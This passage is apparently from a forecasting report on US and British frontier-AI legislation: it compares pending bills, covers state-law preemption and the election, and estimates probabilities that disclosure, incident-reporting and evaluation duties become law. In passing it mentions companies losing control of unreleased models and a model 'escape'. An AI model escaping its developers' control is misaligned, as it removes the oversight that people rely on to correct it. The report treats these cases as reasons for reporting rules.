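| Main backers | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) | Trahan (D) | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) |
| Stage | Discussion draft, 2 December | Introduced 3 December | Summary released 19 November | In negotiation, no text published by mid-September |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Disputed |
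| Main safety duty | Meet government standards | Get approval before release | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Power to block a release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a challenge in federal court |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Overridden |

The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, according to its sponsors in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The MONITOR Act's approval system would also lead to disclosure, because a regulator needs information about a model to judge it. But applicants can give officials that information in confidence, so the public might learn little from licensing alone. The Senate draft's duty of care governs conduct, so it would need separate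 reporting terms to guarantee any disclosure.

July's version of the FRONTIER Act had the most detailed reporting duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out its three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.
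- A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also hire a licensed organisation to assess it continuously. About five companies would fall into this tier.

That bill would also have closed the largest gap in California's law. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill's definition of a critical safety incident covered loss of control and the theft of model weights, and the summary does not require death or injury for either. Under that wording, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Reports would have gone to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

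Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If the president signed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. The new administration might not carry them out, just as the SEC stopped defending its climate rule after a change of president.

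The July version of FRONTIER gave the new Under Secretary 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. That is ambitious, given that CISA had three and a half years to finish its rule on cyber incidents and still missed the deadline.

In July, Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored a bipartisan House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Congress could pass this kind of shutdown power or a duty to publish reports without passing the other.

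### Who wants a federal law, and what kind?

On 16 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 20 organisations asked Senate leaders for enforceable government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further. The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They argue that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and that companies have not been open about losing control of unreleased models. California later claimed that OpenAI had privately admitted to more than 80 such cases, which is consistent with that complaint.

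Several company leaders also want federal rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to some degree to every bill in the table, because even if Congress orders companies to publish test results, readers can't compare them until there are agreed tests.

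In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Democratic senator Adam Schiff welcomed the companies' requests for regulation and argued for a law that would put independent monitors inside every company. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals.

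The charge is hard to apply to the July FRONTIER Act, which put its heaviest duties on about five of the largest companies. It is easier to apply to a draft bill that Anthropic gave lawmakers in confidence and Politico obtained in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

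Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic lost two models to export controls for almost three weeks, so it is understandable that it wants a clear legal threshold, but the draft's threshold is very high. Anthropic said the bill contained policies it had advocated openly since June. After the criticism, it said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

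Other people mainly want one national standard. Obernolte said his June draft was a step towards "a clear federal framework that promotes innovation" (Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). The draft's supporters argue that consistent rules would reduce fragmentation (American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). The patchwork of state frontier disclosure laws is still small because California, New York and Illinois share a template, but it could grow as the patchwork of data breach laws did.

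Competition with China is a better argument against licensing than against mandatory reporting. A licensing system could delay an American model while a Chinese one went on sale. A reporting duty would cause very little delay, because the large developers already write similar documents for California and the EU. Detailed public reports could help foreign competitors, but the state laws address this by letting companies remove trade secrets and security details.

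### Why preemption is so hard to settle

Preemption was the basis of the original deal between Obernolte and Trahan. Their June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some Republicans also object. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*), and Celeste Maloy wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards.

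By December none of the three published proposals overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". The change makes the bills more attractive to consumer groups and most Democrats, but removes what Obernolte and Ted Cruz wanted most. In early December Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined her revised bill. Disagreement over whether federal law should override state laws has also helped keep Congress from passing a general law on data breaches.

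The dispute also puts existing disclosure at risk. If Congress overrode the state laws and imposed weaker duties or none, the public would get less information than it does now.

### What the November election changes

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then dies. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a month left. Congress can act quickly after an election, and it passed the law on side effects of non-prescription drugs in a post-election session in December 2006. The AI bills are much less ready than that bill was, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

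From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Maria Cantwell could replace Cruz and return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. In October she published principles that would have NIST set standards for frontier models and require developers to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell took no part in the talks led by John Thune, the outgoing majority leader, so the Senate draft may not survive in its reported form. The new chairs can also subpoena companies and officials, which could reveal information without a new law.

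Passing a law is harder. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the Democrats held only 47 seats before the election. With 51 seats, they would still need nine Republicans. A special budget procedure requires only a simple majority, but it excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental, and would probably exclude a duty to publish safety reports for that reason.

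Trump could then veto the bill. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 members of the House if everybody votes. If Democrats held 51 Senate seats, they would need 16 Republicans, so the president's view matters a great deal. In June the White House was sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Since then the White House has delayed releases and negotiated deadlines for audits, so it may object less to federal control over AI than to Congress writing the terms.

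A narrow disclosure duty has better prospects than a licensing law because Congress could add it to a spending or defence bill that the president needs to sign. Greenhouse gas reporting is a close precedent. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2006, when George W. Bush, a Republican, was president. Thirteen months later, he signed a spending law with a few lines on greenhouse gases that made thousands of industrial facilities report their emissions.

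## When will the remaining AI commitments become legally required?

The United States and Britain will probably each lack a national law on frontier AI disclosure at the end of 2030. This report estimates a 12% chance that Congress will require published model reports by the end of 2027, and a 39% chance by the end of 2030. A federal duty to report AI incidents is slightly more likely. The probabilities below are also this report's estimates unless the text names another forecaster.

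### How unusual are the AI laws so far?

California's laws on safety frameworks and public model reports came 1.4 and 2.2 years, respectively, after the voluntary schemes began. The fastest of the 20 historical schemes took about three and a half years to become law. At the historical rate for young schemes, 2.1% a year, a scheme has about a 5% chance of becoming law within 2.2 years.

Counting from July 2023, three of six jurisdictions legislated that quickly: the EU, South Korea and California, whose law New York and Illinois then copied. Britain, Japan and the US federal government did not. If each of the six had a 5% chance of legislating that quickly, the chance of three or more doing so would be about 0.2%. The EU arguably shouldn't count, because it was already drafting its Act in 2021, but the chance of two or more of the other five doing so would still be only about 2%.

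AI disclosure has therefore become law unusually fast, but how much faster than the historical schemes depends on the starting date. If the count starts with model cards in January 2019, California took longer than three of those schemes and less time than the rest. About a third of the ESG guidelines became mandatory within five years, so there are also precedents for a quick change.

The places that have not legislated seem to be on a typical timeline. Their AI commitments are about 3.4 years old, and 95% of the historical schemes were still voluntary at that age.

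### Five forecasts and how to settle them

Someone with no knowledge of the subject could test each forecast by reading the law. The deadlines are 31 December in 2027, 2028 and 2030.

| Forecast | What would make it true | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Published model reports | A signed US federal law requires AI developers to publish a document on the capabilities or risks of each new model it covers | An executive order, a company promise or a confidential filing |
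| Federal incident reports | A signed federal law or final federal rule requires AI developers to tell a federal agency about serious incidents involving their models | A general cybersecurity rule with no duty specific to AI developers |
| Outside evaluation | A federal or state law, or a final rule, requires developers to submit frontier models to outsiders for dangerous-capability tests before release | An audit of paperwork, or a voluntary review |
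| British statute | An Act of Parliament receives royal assent and imposes any of these three duties on AI developers | A code, guidance or a government promise |
| Loss of SB 53 | California can no longer enforce at least two of SB 53's duties on frameworks, release reports and incidents, because of repeal or federal preemption | An amendment that keeps the duties, or a ruling based on free speech |

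The last forecast counts even if a federal law replaces California's duties with equivalent ones.

### Published model reports, step by step

The historical average is 3.1% a year, but the Hugging Face attack justifies a higher starting rate. This forecast uses the bottom of the range for harms that the public notices, a 25% chance over two years, because the attack killed nobody and the range comes from a biased list of past harms. That works out to about 13.4% a year (1 − √0.75), which applies until July 2028.

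From July 2028 the forecast uses a rate of 8.9%, halfway between the rate for a quiet period and the rate after a harm. The quiet rate is 4.4%, the historical figure for schemes in their sixth to 25th years, but AI companies may not have a quiet period. Herbosch describes two other incidents that came to light in 2026, one involving RubyGems, a library of free software, and the other an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Australian one.

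Five adjustments follow:

- **Few firms: no change.** A law for a handful of companies is easier to run. But many of the laws in the histories also began with a small group of large firms, so the base rate already includes most of this advantage.
- **Existing templates: multiply by 1.2.** CSIS found four measures that recur in American state bills and foreign laws, including published safety frameworks and risk assessments. Congress could copy them, but in the histories a template shortened the drafting more than the wait for a decision.
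- **Company support: multiply by 1.5.** OpenAI is lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, as LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports. Companies already under state rules helped to bring about federal rules on workplace chemicals and food labels.
- **Divided government: multiply by 0.5 until the end of 2028, then by 0.75.** A bill needs Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. The later figure allows for not knowing who will win the 2028 elections.
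- **Immature testing methods: no change.** A developer can publish the results of whatever tests it ran, even if nobody agrees on the best ones.

Together these multiply the starting rate by 0.9 in 2027 and 2028 (1.2 × 1.5 × 0.5), and by 1.35 afterwards.

| Year | Starting rate | Multiplier | Chance during the year, if not yet law | Chance of enactment by year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 13.4% | 0.9 | 12% | 12% |
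| 2028 | 11.2% | 0.9 | 10% | 21% |
| 2029 | 8.9% | 1.35 | 12% | 30% |
| 2030 | 8.9% | 1.35 | 12% | 39% |

The 2028 starting rate is the average of 13.4% for half the year and 8.9% for the other half. The final column is cumulative, so the figure for 2028 is 1 − (0.88 × 0.90), or 21%.

The duty would probably take effect about a year after the law is signed. Most of the state duties on model reports start within about a year of signature, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Three of the 13 historical requirements adopted since 2020 never took effect, but none was a federal statute, so this risk lowers the forecast probability by only 15%. The duty therefore has a 26% chance of being in force by the end of 2030.

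### The other new duties

The next three forecasts use the same method. For comparison, the table repeats the multipliers for published reports, and its last column separates evidence from judgement.

| Adjustment | Published reports | Incident reports | Outside evaluation | British statute | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate, 2027 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 8.9% | Evidence, from a biased list of harms |
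| Few firms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Judgement |
| Existing templates | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | Evidence for a faster start, judgement for enactment |
| Company support | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 | Evidence for the direction, judgement for the size |
| Political conditions, 2027 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Vote counts and judgement |
| Political conditions, 2028 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 | Vote counts and judgement |
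| Political conditions, 2029–30 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | Judgement |
| Immature testing | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | Mostly judgement |

**Incident reports** are slightly more likely than published reports to become legally required, because an agency might be able to require them without a new law, as the pipeline and bank regulators did for cyberattacks in 2021. The advantage is small because the present administration prefers voluntary agreements. The duty could also take longer to come into effect, since somebody has to define an incident. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology made this point about the term "critical safety incident", citing the delays to CIRCIA. The forecast allows 18 months between the law's enactment and the duty taking effect.

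**Outside evaluation** has more ways to become law, because a single state could require it. California has already passed laws that would support such a requirement. In September 2026, according to LaCasse, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. SB 813 does not require developers to use the designated organizations, but a short amendment could add that requirement.

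An older proposal in Congress, the AI Risk Evaluation Act by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law centres on evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore argues that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

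The main reason for multiplying by 0.6 is a shortage of money and proven methods. Experts have also been doubtful about mandatory audits. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports an exercise in which experts ranked them among the least promising options and favored voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Setting up evaluators would take time, so the forecast allows two years before the duty begins.

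The forecast for a **British statute** starts from a lower rate because the attack happened in America and Parliament was slow to legislate even after thalidomide. Ministers had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025, so passing a law by the end of 2027 would be difficult. After that, a British government with a majority faces fewer obstacles than a US president. The forecast uses a rate of 8.9% throughout and allows 18 months before any duty starts.

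### Could California's law disappear?

Of the duties in the histories, 23 took effect. They have been in force for a combined total of about 700 years, and no legislature has fully repealed any of them. Repeal does happen, since Britain reversed its requirements on company accounts and quarterly statements, which are not among the 23. But California is unlikely to repeal SB 53, especially while OpenAI is asking the state for a stronger law.

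Federal preemption is the larger danger to SB 53. Opponents could try the courts first. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and State of AI lists frontier transparency laws like California's among the most exposed. But there is no federal law on frontier disclosure for SB 53 to conflict with. According to LexBlog, a judge rejected a similar preemption argument against SB 261, California's climate-risk law, finding that the plaintiffs had named no federal law that preempted the mere disclosure of financial risk.

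Congress could still override SB 53's main duties. The forecast uses the figures for incident reports as the chance of a federal frontier law, and assumes that one in three such laws would override those duties. Only the Senate draft would do so among current proposals, but the next president or a Senate compromise could revive the idea. Adding one percentage point a year for repeal, a court ruling or a federal law that only preempts state law gives totals of 6%, 10% and 18%.

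Californians might not learn less if this happened, because the federal law might require the same reports. Another risk is a free-speech ruling against the framework duty, like the Ninth Circuit's decision on SB 261.

### The estimates

| Forecast | Enacted by end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | Likely first day, if enacted in mid-2028 | In force by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
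| Published model reports | 12% | 21% | 39% | Mid-2029 | 26% |
| Federal incident reports | 14% | 25% | 43% | Early 2030 | 25% |
| Outside evaluation | 14% | 25% | 39% | Mid-2030 | 21% |
| British statute | 5% | 15% | 33% | Early 2030 | 17% |
| Loss of SB 53's main duties | 6% | 10% | 18% | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | 15% |

Differences of less than about five percentage points between these forecasts are not meaningful. The forecasts also overlap heavily, because one federal bill could cover reports, incidents, outside evaluation and preemption. Multiplying their probabilities would therefore greatly understate the chance of several duties becoming law together.

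### How often do bills like this pass?

Congress rarely passes AI bills. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of them in the House and Senate (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). At the start of August, a selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law deals with intimate images published without consent, so Congress had enacted no law on frontier safety.

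The success rate of one in dozens is for a single bill, whereas the forecasts cover the chance that any bill containing the duty becomes law. Suppose five serious proposals return in the new Congress and each has a 3% chance. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 14%. The estimate for published reports over the same two years is 21%. The higher figure is defensible because party leaders took part in some of the talks and a reporting duty can be included in a larger bill, but 50% would be hard to defend.

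### What other forecasters think

The closest outside forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions. It gives the probability that a federal law, regulation or executive order "mandating safety checks for AI models" will arrive before 20 January 2029. That probability was 35% in August 2025 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025) and 25% that November (Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024*, 2025). The estimates above for the two federal duties run from 21% to 25% by the end of 2028. They seem low compared with the Metaculus forecasts, which were made before the events of 2026, although the Metaculus question also counts executive orders.

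A newer Metaculus question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, has a much shorter deadline and covers only 2026. In late July, 820 forecasters put the chance at 21%. Under the rules, which Manifold reproduces in its question of the same name, a requirement for incident reporting or safety evaluations counts if it applies based on a model's general capability. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, put the chance at 26% in May.

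Real-money markets are less useful because they don't cover disclosure requirements. "U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?" stood at 9% on the betting site Polymarket on 3 June 2026, with about $99,000 traded, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. To count, a bill must ban some AI systems, restrict their training or use, or require human oversight. The contract described in *AILEGISLATION*, from the betting exchange Kalshi, also requires a ban or restriction. Both markets would still settle as "no" if Congress only ordered every developer to publish its test results.

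In April 2026, Manifold put a much higher probability, 83%, on the US establishing "a policy requiring certain kinds of AI incident reporting" by 2028. Only about 11 people had traded, and a "policy" could be something weaker than a law or final rule. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025) put the chance of such a list existing on 1 January 2030 at 50%. The government could keep a list without requiring anyone to report incidents, so the chance of a legal duty to report could be lower.

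In October 2024, Metaculus forecast a 60% chance that the US would make evaluation "by accredited bodies" for global catastrophic risks mandatory before 2035. An estimate of 39% by the end of 2030 is consistent with that forecast. A government power to block releases looked less likely. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance of such a power over frontier models before 2028.

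Forecasts of preemption provide little evidence. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24% in March 2026, but it covers any kind of AI law. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* is almost exactly the relevant question, but its 50% price reflects one trader and is uninformative. Another small Manifold market, *When will a national law be in force in the US*, gave inconsistent probabilities. It put the chance of a safety law being in force at 69% before 2029 but 66% before 2030, even though any law in force before 2029 also meets the later deadline.

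Experts surveyed by RAND thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk within five to ten years. A reporting duty would be a much smaller step, but their view is a reason not to put the probability for 2030 far above 40%. The final crowd forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was also sceptical. It put the chance of substantive federal AI regulation before 2026 at 1%, and none was enacted.

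### Does AI change too fast for base rates to help?

Cosmetics and railway accounts may be poor guides to a technology whose best model changes every few weeks. The three fast conversions described above support this concern, because they were very unlikely at the historical rates.

One way to test the objection is to set aside the historical cases and use only AI. Counting from July 2023, the six jurisdictions spent a combined 14.7 years without a law, and three of them passed one, a rate of about 20% a year. At that rate, Congress would have a 20% chance of passing a law by the end of 2027, 37% by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2030. Leaving out the EU, which had started early, lowers those figures to 14%, 27% and 47%.

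These are somewhat higher than the estimates for published reports, and they are probably too optimistic about Congress, because a federal bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the laws in California and South Korea did not. Faster models can produce more incidents and more pressure to legislate, but they don't change how a bill becomes law. The federal commitments are already past the age at which the EU, South Korea and California acted.

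The objection is strongest for 2030. If AI is doing most of its own development by then, the government might impose far more than disclosure, or companies might keep their strongest models for internal use and release little that a model report would cover. We can't infer much about that world from the history of disclosure laws, so the 2030 column is the least reliable.

### Is the recent alarm overweighted?

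The opposite objection is that public attention fades before Congress acts. In September 2026, for example, senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune worked on a safety bill after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as essentially gone.

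Some of the pressure also went into the companies' September accord with the White House, which may itself have made a law less likely.

How the attack is treated affects the forecast more than any other choice. Without it, the starting rate is 3.1% in 2027 and 2028 and 4.4% afterwards. With the same adjustments, the chance of a law on published reports falls to 3% by the end of 2027, 6% by the end of 2028 and 16% by the end of 2030. Using the top of the range for harms instead, 50% within two years, gives 26%, 42% and 65%.

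The low end of the range still seems right. Some of the quick laws in the histories followed events that killed nobody, such as the break-in at California's data centre. Sponsors published or introduced two of the three current House and Senate texts in December, months after the attack. But nearly five months of the two-year period have passed without a federal duty. If Congress still hasn't created one by July 2028, the higher rate should be dropped.

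### What should change these numbers?

Some early evidence will come from the new Congress. House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena companies, according to LaCasse, although members of existing committees may resist losing authority to it. Creating the committee would be weak evidence that the remaining commitments will become law, while a bill reaching the floor of either chamber would be strong evidence. The changes suggested below are judgements.

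| Forecast | What should raise it | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Published model reports | One chamber passes a spending or defence bill containing the duty: about 40% for the end of 2027 | No committee vote on a frontier bill during 2027: about 10% for the end of 2028 |
| Federal incident reports | Investigators trace deaths or a long loss of public services to a frontier model: double the figures for 2027 and 2028 | Two years without another widely reported escape: cut the 2030 figure by a third |
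| Outside evaluation | A committee in Sacramento approves a bill making developers use SB 813's evaluators: about 35% for the end of 2028 | California fails to designate any evaluators by January 2028: about 15% for the end of 2028 |
| British statute | Ministers introduce a frontier AI bill in 2027: about 50% for the end of 2028 | Ministers announce a legislative programme without one: about 7% for the end of 2028 |
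| Loss of SB 53's main duties | A bill that overrides state frontier laws passes the Senate: about 50% for the end of that Congress | Congress passes a federal frontier law that expressly keeps stronger state laws: about 3% for 2030 |
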